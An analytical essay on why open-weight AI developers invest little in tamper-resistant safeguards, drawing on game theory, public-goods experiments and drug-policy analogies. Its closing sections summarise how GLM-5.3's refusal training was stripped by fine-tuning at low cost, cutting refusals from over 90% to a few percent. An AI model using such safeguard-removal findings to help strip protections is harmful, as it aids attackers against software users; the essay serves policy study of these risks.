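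Casper and colleagues stress that a developer's silence doesn't prove it did nothing. It may filter its data without writing about it, perhaps because it sees the details as a trade secret. But this possibility is hard to reconcile with the objection about reputation, because a developer that expected tamper resistance to improve its reputation would have strong reason to advertise it. Either developers mostly weren't doing the work, or they didn't expect to be rewarded for it.

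The survey ends in October 2025, and the evidence from 2026 is patchier. Z.ai reported no safeguard results for GLM-5.2, as noted above. It was more careful two months later with GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find software vulnerabilities. It first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It later opened access more widely and published the weights last, after completing its safety evaluations, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Z.ai wrote that document with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

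Staged release gives defenders time to fix flaws, but it does not make safeguards any harder to strip from the published weights. The framework also treats testing what a model can do after malicious fine-tuning as necessary before release. Tse and colleagues do not say whether Z.ai's evaluations of GLM-5.3 included such tests.

Moonshot's decision to cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence against the argument. The company took a commercial risk that apparently no law required. So at least one developer had some reason to invest, though a single case can't show whether it invested enough.

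### Perhaps the methods do not work yet

A simpler reason developers may hold back is that the available methods are not good enough. Casper and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation for their survey results. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, technical safeguards for open-weight models "remain immature". A year later, Tse and colleagues write that off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail when testers try the full range of ways to tamper with a model.

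This explanation may be enough for tamper-resistant training. If a safeguard lasts for a few hundred steps of fine-tuning and makes the model worse at other things, it would not be worth using even for a developer that bore all the harm from misuse.

It works less well for filtering. Some of the surveyed models predate the latest research. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was released in January 2025, seven months before *Deep Ignorance*. But the paper's filter has been public since the paper came out, and it takes so little compute to run that it might be worth using even if it stops only unskilled people.

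The explanation hardly applies to tampering tests, because a developer can run one without a working safeguard. The test shows what malicious users could do with the model, which is most useful to know when the safeguards are weak. OpenAI ran such a test in August 2025. Other developers could correctly reply that no standard procedure exists. They may also prefer not to have an alarming result on record just before a release.

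Poor methods can themselves result from poor incentives. Casper and colleagues write that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models, and that the work is also risky for researchers because any safeguard will resist only so much tampering. Consistent with this, neither *Deep Ignorance* nor DETER came from a company that sells AI models.

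Several kinds of evidence could help to tell the two explanations apart:

- **Adoption over time.** Someone could repeat the survey for models that developers started training in 2026. If independent tests confirmed that filtering works and developers then adopted it quickly, the methods were the main obstacle. If they still didn't adopt it, incentives would be the likelier cause.
- **Differences between developers.** All developers can read the same papers, but some have more to lose from a scandal. OpenAI, the only one in the survey to report tampering tests, has a valuable closed business to protect. This fits the incentive explanation, though it is only one case.
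- **Research budgets.** A developer that wants tamper resistance but finds the methods inadequate should be paying someone to improve them.

Weak methods and weak incentives need different remedies. Özcan and colleagues call on public and philanthropic funders to support research into safeguards. This is the right response if weak methods are the obstacle, but it would achieve much less if developers had no reason to use the results. At present, weak methods seem to explain most of the lack of tamper-resistant training, while weak incentives better explain the lack of tests.

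### Is low investment a failure?

Some people accept that developers invest little in tamper resistance but don't object, because they think most safeguards belong downstream of the model. The AI Frontiers commentary calls risk management "a shared task". Developers can clean their data and train refusals, but companies that build applications can also filter requests, banks can block suspicious payments, security firms can fix vulnerabilities, and suppliers of fertiliser or synthetic DNA can check who is buying. If a dollar does more good downstream, developers are right to spend little on tamper resistance.

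Safeguards can also do harm. In Commey's model, a safeguard on an open-weight model reduces misuse by opportunistic attackers by a fraction δ, but also reduces the model's value to defenders by a fraction *f*. Sophisticated attackers are unaffected because they remove the safeguard. Suppose opportunistic misuse costs $100 million a year and defensive use is worth $500 million. A safeguard with δ = 0.3 and *f* = 0.05 saves $30 million and costs $25 million, so it is just worth having. If *f* is 0.1, the safeguard costs $50 million and society is better off without it.

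Much therefore depends on how many attackers are opportunistic. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. Better tamper resistance would raise δ by stopping some of the people who can strip today's safeguards. It is worth investing in if it doesn't raise *f* too much.

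The case for relying on downstream safeguards is strongest in biology, where attackers need materials that suppliers can refuse to sell. It is weaker for hacking, which requires no such purchase. Filters in applications don't help much in either field, because someone running a private copy of a model can leave them out. The commentary appeared in August 2025, when its author could argue that even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. By June 2026, CAISI had found in tests that GLM-5.2 was as good at hacking as a leading closed model from four months earlier.

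In the earlier example of a $20 million training run, filtering and the added risk of a failed run together cost about $1.17 million. On a rough calculation, protecting forty such models a year would cost about $47 million, not counting any loss of performance. This spending would pay for itself if it reduced the annual chance of a $10 billion disaster by about half a percentage point. The disagreement is about whether it could, which depends mainly on how many would-be attackers can neither remove a model's protections nor find an equally good unprotected model.

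## Which game the developers are playing

Developers may invest less in tamper resistance than would be best for the public, yet have no wish to invest more. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, defines a collective action problem as a situation in which all the players would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes it will do better by not cooperating. Companies that harm outsiders therefore face a collective action problem among themselves only if the outcome is also bad for the companies.

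Developers may spend too little on tamper resistance for three different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. If they doubt that the others will invest, they may only need reassurance. If they can benefit from the others' spending without paying, they need a penalty or a reward as well. If nearly all the benefit goes to outsiders, developers have little to gain from an agreement with each other, so somebody outside the industry has to pay or compel them.

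### How separate efforts combine

Which of these situations the developers face depends partly on how their efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the possibilities with city walls. If a city's safety depends on the strength of the whole wall, protection is a summation good, a shared benefit whose level is the total of all contributions. If attackers climb over wherever the wall is lowest, protection is a weakest-link good, whose level depends only on the lowest contribution. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, protection is a best-shot good, whose level depends only on the highest contribution.

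Varian builds on work by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who introduced weakest-link goods in 1983 with a story about an imaginary island, Anarchia. *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) retells the story. The island has no government, and each citizen builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. The land is flat, so if the sea gets over one dike, it floods everyone. Open-weight developers are in much the same position if attackers can freely switch between models, because the model whose safeguards are easiest to remove determines how much protection everyone has.

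In Varian's model of a summation good, the player with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, and everyone else free rides, enjoying the result without contributing. With a weakest-link good, the player with the lowest ratio determines the outcome, because nobody gains by contributing more than the lowest contributor. A larger group is more likely to include somebody with very low costs, which helps to provide a summation good, but it is also more likely to include somebody with very high costs, and one such player is enough to spoil a weakest-link good. If protection against misuse is a weakest-link good, each additional developer with a capable model may make it harder to provide.

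### Five developers and three games

Suppose five developers release models of similar capability. Each chooses whether to invest in tamper resistance, at a private cost *c* of $2 million. The private benefit *b* is what the developer itself gains by investing, for instance because a ban on open weights becomes less likely.

In the weakest-link case, suppose each developer gains *b* = $3 million, but only if all five invest. Each then comes out $1 million ahead. If any developer doesn't invest, those that did lose their $2 million. If *P* is the chance that all four others invest, investing is profitable on average when 3*P* − 2 > 0, so *P* must exceed 2/3. If the four decide independently, each has to be about 90% likely to invest, because 0.9 multiplied by itself four times is about 0.66. With twenty developers, the figure would be 98%. This is an assurance game, meaning that each player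 wants to contribute only if confident that the others will. It has two equilibria, one in which everyone invests and one in which nobody does.

Now suppose protection is a summation good, and each developer that invests brings $0.8 million to every developer, itself included. If all five invest, each receives $4 million and pays $2 million, netting $2 million. But a developer that skips the investment while the other four pay gets $3.2 million, and one that invests alone loses $1.2 million. Whatever the others do, investing leaves a developer $1.2 million worse off, so nobody invests, even though all would gain if all did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Confidence that the others will invest doesn't help here, because a developer still does better by skipping. The ten developers who feared a ban in the earlier example have the same problem.

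Finally, if *b* in the weakest-link game falls to $0.5 million, each developer loses $1.5 million even if all five invest. But if universal investment would also spare outsiders $50 million of harm, it would leave society as a whole $42.5 million better off (the $50 million plus the developers' $2.5 million in benefits, minus their $10 million in costs). This is a pure externality, in which the contributors lose even if all contribute, and only outsiders gain. The five developers would therefore agree among themselves not to invest.

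| Payoff to one developer | Weakest link, *b* = $3 million | Summation, $0.8 million to each | Weakest link, *b* = $0.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five invest | +$1 million | +$2 million | −$1.5 million |
| Only this developer invests | −$2 million | −$1.2 million | −$2 million |
| Only this developer does not invest | 0 | +$3.2 million | 0 |
| Nobody invests | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Name of the game | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Pure externality |

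Under a pure weakest link, identical developers can do better by coordinating only when *b* exceeds *c*. They are never in a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that doesn't invest removes the benefit it would otherwise get for free. A prisoner's dilemma is possible with a summation good. In the example, an investment is worth $0.8 million to the developer that makes it and $4 million to all five together, and it costs something between those two amounts. If attackers always switch to the weakest model and developers gain too little from preventing misuse to cover the cost, this is not a prisoner's dilemma, because they would not be better off if they all invested.

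Real developers differ in how much they benefit, and a weakest-link good can fail because one of them doesn't invest. Suppose that investing costs $2 million, and that universal investment is worth $3 million to each of four developers but only $1.5 million to the fifth. The fifth would lose $0.5 million by joining, so it stays out and the others get nothing. The four could pay it $0.6 million to join and still be $3.4 million ahead in total. Askell and colleagues note that cooperation becomes more likely when the players can bargain over the gains.

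Other models of AI competition also find that a dilemma arises only in a middle range. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which a developer that ignores safety works *s* times as fast but risks losing everything. If the race is short and *s* is 1.5, the developers face a dilemma only when that risk is between 33% and 78%. Above that range, they tend to be careful anyway. Below it, ignoring safety is best for the developers as a group, but the model measures welfare by their average payoff, which excludes harm to outsiders.

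Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for two AI firms that choose how fast to advance. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and its probability depends on how far the leading firm has got ahead of safety research, so one firm can undo the other's restraint. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium is a race. At intermediate risk both racing and restraint are equilibria, and at high risk only restraint is. The firms respond only to the danger to their own profits, so they would treat a disaster that mostly hurt other people much like a low risk.

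### When a lone investor keeps part of the benefit

The weakest-link example, in which a developer that invests alone gains nothing, is probably too pessimistic. A developer whose own model has safeguards that are hard to remove is at least less likely to be blamed for a disaster. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies cases of this kind, in which protection is worth something by itself but worth more when others are protected too.

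Their main example has two airlines, each of which decides whether to screen its passengers' checked bags. Screening costs 185 per trip, in arbitrary units. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in one of its own bags, so screening is worth 200. (The probabilities are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.) But some bags arrive from the other airline, and there is no time to screen them again. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is a 10% chance that one of its bags destroys the plane anyway. Screening is then worth only 180, because in one case out of ten the airline would have stopped its own bomb and lost the plane regardless.

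Each airline therefore screens if the other does, since 200 is more than 185, and otherwise doesn't, since 180 is less. It is an equilibrium for both to screen and also for neither to, but both are much better off screening, because each then spends 185 instead of expecting to lose 280. In general, there are two equilibria when *pL*(1 − *q*) < *c* < *pL*, where *p* is the chance of a loss from the airline's own bags, *q* the chance of a loss from the other airline's, *L* the size of the loss, and *c* the cost of screening.

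Which game the airlines are in depends on the price of screening. Below 180, each would screen regardless of what the other did. Between 180 and 200, they are in an assurance game. Between 200 and 280, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because both would be better off if both screened, but neither wants to. Above 280, screening isn't worth it even if both do it. A developer's cost of tamper resistance also varies with the field it is trying to protect and the quality of the available methods, so developers may not always be in the same game.

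Airlines differ from AI developers because a bomb can explode only once, so adding more airlines doesn't much increase the danger to any one of them. Kunreuther and Heal contrast this with computer viruses, which can spread from one unprotected machine to every other machine on the network. By their formula, and with the same probabilities, protecting a computer is worth 200 if all the others are protected, 131 if four others are unprotected, and 24 if twenty are. A model stripped of its safeguards is more like a virus, since people can copy the file without limit. If any developer's model could trigger a ban on all of them, a developer with many careless competitors has little reason to be careful.

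More hopefully, a few players in this version of the game may be able to tip the rest. Suppose protection costs 150 in a network of five computers. Nobody wants to go first, because protection is worth only 131 to an owner with four unprotected neighbours. But if two owners commit, each of the other three has only two unprotected neighbours, so protection is worth 162 to them and all three follow. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) shows how to find the smallest group that can tip the others, and that this group is also the cheapest. In the pure weakest-link example, by contrast, four of the five developers have to commit before the last one is sure to gain by joining. How much of the benefit a lone investor keeps therefore matters, and it depends mainly on displacement.

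### Only one developer has to invent a method

Somebody has to invent a method for tamper resistance before developers can adopt it, and the examples so far have not separated these two steps. Invention is closer to a best-shot good, because once one team has published a good filter, a second team gains little by inventing another that works equally well.

Suppose that a method costs $2 million to develop and is worth $3 million to each of the five developers. One of them could develop it alone and gain $1 million, while the other four copied it and gained $3 million each. So each would like another to do it. If all five developed it separately, they would spend $10 million to get what they could have had for $2 million. And if the method were worth only $0.8 million to each, none would develop it, although it would be worth $4 million to the group. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest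 Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed in laboratory experiments the theoretical prediction that people free-ride most on best-shot goods and least on weakest-link goods.

Inventing a method is a best-shot good, so it needs only one contributor, who doesn't have to be a developer. Outside researchers invented filtering and suppression, but they can't adopt a method for a company. If attackers can choose between models, adoption is closer to a weakest-link good, and a method that four out of five developers use may protect very little.

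Research is partly a summation good, because several methods can complement each other, as filtering and suppression do. Research also affects the game that developers face when they decide whether to adopt a method. In the pure externality above, each developer gained $0.5 million and paid $2 million. If a better method lowered the cost to $0.4 million, they would be in an assurance game. If they are already in one, a lower cost reduces how confident each developer must be that the others will invest. With *b* at $3 million, halving *c* to $1 million lowers the required probability for each of the other four from 90% to 76%.

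### Experiments with the weakest link

In experiments, people playing an assurance game often fail to reach the outcome they all want, even though none of them would have a reason to leave it once they got there.

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports what happened when students played such a game for money. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design in detail and traces the idea to Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all cooperate, but can each catch rabbits alone. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort level from 1 to 7, without talking to each other. A student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest level anyone in the group had chosen, minus 10 cents times their own level. Each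 student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents. After each round the students learned the lowest choice and played again.

The students' choices varied widely at first, but within ten rounds 72% of them were at the lowest level. The payoffs help explain why. Choosing a higher level costs half of what it earns when everyone else also chooses it, so it pays on average only if the chance that they all will is above 50%. In a group of 16, each of the 15 others would have to be about 95% likely to choose it.

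The students understood the game. When the experimenters made effort free, 96% chose the highest level by the fifth round. When the experimenters brought back the cost, which made cooperation risky again, 84% were at the lowest level within five rounds. This is a bad sign for temporary subsidies meant to keep developers investing after the money runs out.

Pairs did much better. When the same two students played together repeatedly, 90% reached the highest level within seven rounds. When the partners changed every round, there was no clear trend, so even small groups seem to need continued contact to coordinate well.

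Later experimenters mostly confirmed that large groups fail, until Riedl, Rohde and Strobel let the players choose their partners. They used the same payoffs in groups of 8 and 24 over 30 rounds. In some groups, everybody had to play with everybody else. In others, two people interacted only if both agreed to, and each player's result depended on the lowest effort among their own partners. Having more partners meant higher earnings.

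In the groups of eight, average effort was 4.00 when players couldn't choose their partners and 6.85 when they could. Nine of the ten groups that could choose settled on the highest effort level within ten rounds, and groups of 24 did well too. Riedl and colleagues attribute this to exclusion. Players dropped the partner who had chosen the lowest effort 38.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for partners who had done at least as much as they had. Most low contributors raised their effort after being dropped. About half of the exclusions reduced the excluder's own earnings in the short term. In the published version, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2016) add that choosing partners helped even when exclusion didn't materially affect the person excluded.

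### Do companies behave like students?

A handful of AI developers is fewer than 16 students but more than a pair. The closest comparison is probably the groups of eight people who could not choose their partners. Of the eight such groups, three reached the highest effort level for part of the experiment, and in four others average effort quickly fell towards the minimum. Which developers matter depends on the kind of misuse, because a model is only useful to an attacker if it is capable enough. There could be a few such developers for the most difficult attacks and dozens for simpler ones.

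Companies have some advantages over the students. They make decisions in teams, and *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination* (Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter, 2010) reports that teams of three coordinated much more efficiently than individuals in experiments with 1,101 participants. However, three people in a laboratory are very different from a company with a legal department and shareholders. Companies can also talk to each other, within the limits of competition law. In the earlier studies that Riedl and colleagues review, communication helped reliably only in very small groups, and results for somewhat larger groups were mixed.

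Timing may help more, because developers release models at different times and can watch each other, whereas the students chose simultaneously. Varian shows that in a weakest-link game with two players who move in turn, the only equilibrium is the best one. The same reasoning applies to the five developers. If four have visibly invested, the fifth gains $1 million by joining them. The fourth can foresee this, so it invests too, and so on back to the first. With a summation good, however, Varian finds that moving in turn leads to the same total effort or less, because whoever goes first can leave the work to somebody else.

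This reasoning depends on developers being able to see what the others have done. The students could read everyone's payoffs from a table, and after every round they knew exactly what the lowest effort was. Developers know much less about each other, since they rarely publish tampering tests and it's hard to judge how long a filter lasts just from knowing that it exists. They may not even know whether *b* exceeds *c* for their competitors.

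Two other differences make the developers' problem harder. First, a poor choice in the experiment affected only one round, but a poorly protected model stays available even after its developer protects the next one better, and it remains a weak link until it is too outdated to be useful to attackers. Second, exclusion worked in the laboratory partly because players who dropped a low contributor no longer suffered from that person's low effort. Developers can refuse to work with a careless competitor, but attackers can still download its model. Exclusion could put pressure on the careless developer, as it did on the students, but it wouldn't protect anyone in the meantime.

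### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues describe more generally when companies are likely to cooperate on safety. A company compares how well it expects to do by cooperating and by not cooperating, given how likely it thinks the others are to cooperate. They derive five factors from this comparison. The table applies these to open-weight developers, separately for filtering out dangerous biology and cutting hacking data. The verdicts are judgements based on the evidence about costs and incentives above.

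| Factor | Meaning | Dangerous biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the others to cooperate | Mostly absent | Mostly absent |
| Shared upside | All gain a lot if all cooperate | Uncertain, differs by country | Uncertain, differs by country |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs little | Mostly holds | Doubtful |
| Low advantage | There is little to gain by letting the others cooperate alone | Mostly holds | Probably fails |
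| Shared downside | All lose a lot if nobody cooperates | Partly holds | Partly holds |

Trust is the factor most obviously missing. Developers in different countries compete closely and can't easily check each other's safeguards. Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2019) found that groups with closer social ties did better in weakest-link experiments, mainly because their members held different beliefs about what others would do rather than because they cared more about each other. This is encouraging because a shared test could change developers' beliefs without closer ties between them. Askell and colleagues warn that trust can also break down, because when one company visibly loses trust in another, the second has a reason to respond in kind.

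The gains from cooperation are hard to judge because they depend heavily on the threat of restrictions, which probably matters more to American developers than to Chinese ones. Some developers would also lose less than others if nobody invested. OpenAI and Google might gain customers for their closed models if governments restricted open ones, although both signed the July letter supporting open weights.

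Developers risk little by filtering biology content, because filtering it is inexpensive and few customers miss what is removed. They risk more by filtering hacking content, because they could lose many customers if the filter also weakens the model's ordinary programming ability.

For the same reason, a developer may gain a lot by keeping hacking data when its competitors cut it. This can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. In the weakest-link example, a developer got nothing if it stayed out while the other four invested, and would have gained $1 million by joining them. But if staying out also wins it customers worth $1.5 million, it will stay out. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are close together, and open-weight models are easy for customers to switch between.

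Repetition could make up for some of this. Developers release new models often, and Askell and colleagues point out that players who meet repeatedly can reward cooperation and retaliate against those who don't cooperate. Suppose the developers in the summation example all invest until one skips, and then all stop for good. Skipping gains a developer $1.2 million once but costs it $2 million in every later round. On average, skipping loses money if the chance of another round is always above 37.5%. But the threat works only if the others notice the skipping. Fudenberg and Koh find the same obstacle in their model, where firms that can hide their latest capabilities for a while have more to gain by secretly breaking from mutual restraint.

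Coordination looks more promising for biology than for hacking. If American developers expect a biological disaster to bring restrictions, they may be in an assurance game or something close to it. For hacking, a prisoner's dilemma or a pure externality seems more likely. Chinese developers complicate both cases, because a weakest-link good requires their participation too.

### How to tell the games apart

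Askell and colleagues note that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game, but not the other way round. If it is unclear which of the two games developers are playing, a binding agreement with penalties is therefore safer than reassurance, though harder to negotiate. If the problem is instead a pure externality, neither is likely to appeal to developers, and only liability, regulation or public money would make a difference.

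One way to find out which game developers are playing is to ask them whether they would invest if they knew that all the others had, and whether they would support a rule that forced everyone, including themselves, to invest. A developer in an assurance game should answer yes to both questions. In a prisoner's dilemma it should answer no to the first and yes to the second, and in a pure externality no to both. Developers might not answer honestly, but their lobbying gives some indication of their views. Askell and colleagues mention that Microsoft called for regulation that would make companies reduce the risks of facial recognition, as one would expect from a company that wants to act but not alone.

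Open-weight developers have been less forthcoming about tamper resistance. The open letter that Microsoft and others signed in July 2026 did not ask for a rule that would bind them all. This fits a pure externality, but it also fits a reasonable fear that lawmakers would write a bad rule. Moonshot's decision to cut hacking data is harder to match to one of the three games, because the company had no apparent assurance that its competitors would do the same, and a developer that cared only about its own payoff would not invest alone in any of them. Either Moonshot gained enough by acting alone to justify the decision, or it was willing to accept a loss.

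## What one developer's protection is worth when other models can be stripped

A developer that protects its model when competitors don't protect theirs, as Moonshot may have done when it cut hacking data, could prevent a lot of harm or none, depending on whether misusers can get the same help elsewhere. The argument that developers underinvest assumes that misusers can, because people can switch models (premise 3) and competitors' models are about as capable and about as easy to strip (premise 4). The weakest-link model includes both assumptions. Neither always holds, because some misusers don't switch and the best open-weight model is sometimes well ahead of the next one.

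### Who would switch

Displacement, the move from a protected model to an unprotected one, depends on who the misusers are. A criminal group that attacks companies for a living will probably try several models and use whichever works, so one developer's safeguards delay it only briefly. Someone who asks for help on impulse may give up after a refusal. Others would like to switch but can't, perhaps because the unprotected model needs hardware they can't afford.

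Commey's model compares releasing an AI model with restricting access to it. It assigns each kind of actor a rate λ of finding an adequate substitute for a restricted model, so the chance that an actor still lacks one after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). With Commey's baseline value of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, they wait about a year on average, and 39% still have no substitute after twelve months. For opportunists λ may be close to zero, in which case they go without a substitute more or less indefinitely. These values are illustrative, not measured. But the formula applies equally well to a safeguard that holds, because an attacker who can't remove it must also look for another source.

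The rates at which separate routes succeed add up, which limits what one developer can achieve. Suppose an attacker has four independent routes to a comparable model, each taking a year on average. The first success would then come after three months on average. If one developer closes one route, the average wait rises only to four months.

There seems to be no good data on how often misusers switch between AI models, but legitimate users do switch. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after leading American models refused to help, according to Axios. Its engineers are more skilled than most misusers, so the case is weak evidence about what impulsive misusers would do. They could also switch only because GLM-5.2 was good enough. Commey notes that a model can be an adequate substitute for finding software flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion by itself. Protecting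 one model could therefore push nearly all misusers to other models for easy tasks, but few for hard ones.

### A painkiller that became harder to abuse

Economists have closely studied displacement in the case of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller. People who misused the original tablets often crushed them for a stronger effect. In August 2010 the American manufacturer replaced them with tamper-resistant tablets that were much harder to crush.

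*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compares American states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the reformulation. Misuse fell most where it had been most common, so the new tablets worked as intended. But heroin deaths rose fastest in the same states. Alpert and colleagues estimated that the reformulation could explain as much as 80% of the rise in heroin deaths after 2010, and found little sign of a matching fall in overdose deaths overall.

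*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) finds that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb the following month. Heroin deaths climbed faster where heroin had already been easier to get. Evans and colleagues concluded that each opioid death the reformulated tablets prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

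This is about as bad a result as a safeguard can have, but AI developers have some reasons to expect a better one. Many OxyContin users were dependent on opioids and needed a substitute within hours, whereas attackers have no physical need for a model's help. Heroin was also more dangerous than the tablets, while an attacker who gives up the best open-weight model usually ends up with a weaker one. But switching is easier for attackers, who only have to download another open-weight model, than it was for OxyContin users who turned to heroin and had to find a dealer and risk arrest.

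### Visible locks and hidden trackers

Research on theft suggests that people may spend too much or too little on protection, depending on whether criminals can see it. In *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, Shavell (1991) models burglars who choose among houses. A visible lock sends the burglar to a neighbour. The owner ignores the neighbour's loss, and so may spend too much on locks. Hidden protection can't divert burglars, because they don't know which houses have it. It makes burglary riskier everywhere, but most of that benefit goes to other people, so owners spend too little on it.

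In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1998) tested the second half of this by studying Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets the police find a stolen car. Nothing on the outside shows that a car has one. Car theft fell sharply in cities where Lojack became available, and other crime did not change much, so thieves had apparently not just switched to other crimes. In high-crime areas, the benefit to society of an additional Lojack was about fifteen times its cost, and the car's owner received less than a tenth of that benefit.

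Keeping protection secret would not deter attacks on AI models the way it deters car theft. A thief who steals a car with hidden protection may go to prison, but an attacker who picks a well-protected model loses some computing time and tries the next one. The downloaded copy can't alert the police. Tamper resistance is in practice more like a visible lock, because attackers can discover it with little effort.

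The lock analogy also fails, because a householder who diverts a burglar protects their own property, whereas a developer that diverts an attacker mostly protects strangers, and doesn't protect even them if the attacker succeeds with another model. So Shavell's prediction that people overspend on visible protection applies only to the extent that the developer escapes blame by diverting the attacker. Tamper resistance seems to combine the main drawbacks of both devices, since it diverts attackers as a lock does and gives the buyer only a small share of the benefit, as Lojack does.

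### Protection lasts as long as the lead

The harm from displacement depends on which other models misusers can switch to. A model is strippable if someone can easily remove its safeguards. A safeguard reduces harm from people who switch only to the extent that the protected model would be more dangerous without it than the best strippable model already released. That benefit ends when a competitor releases an equally capable strippable model.

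Suppose a new open-weight model would enable $10 million of harm a month beyond what older models enable, and a safeguard would prevent 40% of that additional harm. If competitors take three months to release an equally capable model whose safeguards can be stripped, the safeguard prevents 3 × 0.4 × $10 million = $12 million of harm. If a competitor has already released such a model, the safeguard prevents nothing.

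Even a short lead can justify the expense from society's point of view. In the earlier example of a $20 million training run, filtering and the added risk of a failed run cost about $1.17 million. A safeguard that prevents $4 million of harm a month recovers this in nine days. But a developer that bears 1% of the harm gains only $120,000 from a three-month lead, about a tenth of the cost, and would need a lead of 29 months to break even.

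The example assumes that everyone switches as soon as they can. If a quarter of the prevented harm would have come from people who never switch, the safeguard still prevents $1 million of harm a month after the lead ends. Over a year, it prevents $21 million of harm with a three-month lead and $12 million with no lead. A model that is behind its competitors can therefore still be worth protecting if many impulsive people use it.

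### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to finish its safety evaluation and strengthen the safeguards. Its security partners had access in the meantime, and they had many software flaws to fix. By Z.ai's count, its models had already found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious.

Two weeks of early access is a short head start for defenders. In Commey's model, they gain an exclusive advantage only if they have their protection in place before the weights come out and before attackers find a substitute. If setting up that protection takes 60 days on average, the model's assumptions imply that at most about a fifth of defenders finish within two weeks.

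Z.ai said it had added several layers of protection. The journalists Baptista and Chen list systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring systems presumably run as separate software on Z.ai's servers. If so, people who download the weights get only the trained refusals. Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

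A month after the release, Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Much of this difference comes from how the models are released. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) explains that two of the three techniques can't be tried on a model that customers reach only through the company's servers.

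People put modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release. Anthropic also stripped the model's safeguards. This cost about $4,400 in computing, according to Vonk, and Anthropic estimated that a team with previous experience would need only about $1,200. The model originally refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. Afterwards it refused between 2% and 12%, and it did no worse on science questions.

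The $1,200 covers about 600 chip-hours and no wages. It is the price of undoing refusals, which were the easiest kind of safeguard to undo in the durability experiments. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to be good at finding security flaws and then trained it not to help attackers, so the model still had the dangerous knowledge. An attacker would have to pay more to restore knowledge that the developer had kept out, though nobody seems to have measured how much more for a model of this size. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as the largest model in the durability experiments.

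Vonk points out that Anthropic has a commercial interest here, because it doesn't release its own weights and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Anthropic's analysis describes the release as "without meaningful safeguards" and, according to Vonk, does not mention the two-week delay. Both companies' accounts can be true, since Z.ai may have spent the two weeks working on refusals that turned out to be removable. The modified copies online also suggest that removing the refusals was easy, whatever it cost exactly.

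### Why the leading developer matters most

If GLM-5.3's safeguards had held, attackers would probably have fallen back on Moonshot's Kimi K3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the two models tied on a broad index of benchmarks. But on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks on known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% in Z.ai's own tests, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. A ranking by general ability would have missed GLM-5.3's lead over Kimi K3 on this test.

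The table shows the best score that would have remained available to attackers if a developer had protected its model perfectly.

| Protected models | Best score still available | Model attackers would use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | GLM-5.3 |
| Kimi K3 only | 54.4% | GLM-5.3 |
| GLM-5.3 only | 32.2% | Kimi K3 |
| GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 | 24.4% | GLM-5.2 |

Protecting GLM-5.3 alone would have achieved quite a lot. Against people willing to switch models, protecting Kimi K3 would have become worthwhile only once GLM-5.3 was protected too. The weakest-link model is therefore right about the runner-up, but it understates how much the leader can reduce harm by acting alone. GLM-5.2 was already public, so no later decision could have brought the figure below 24.4%.

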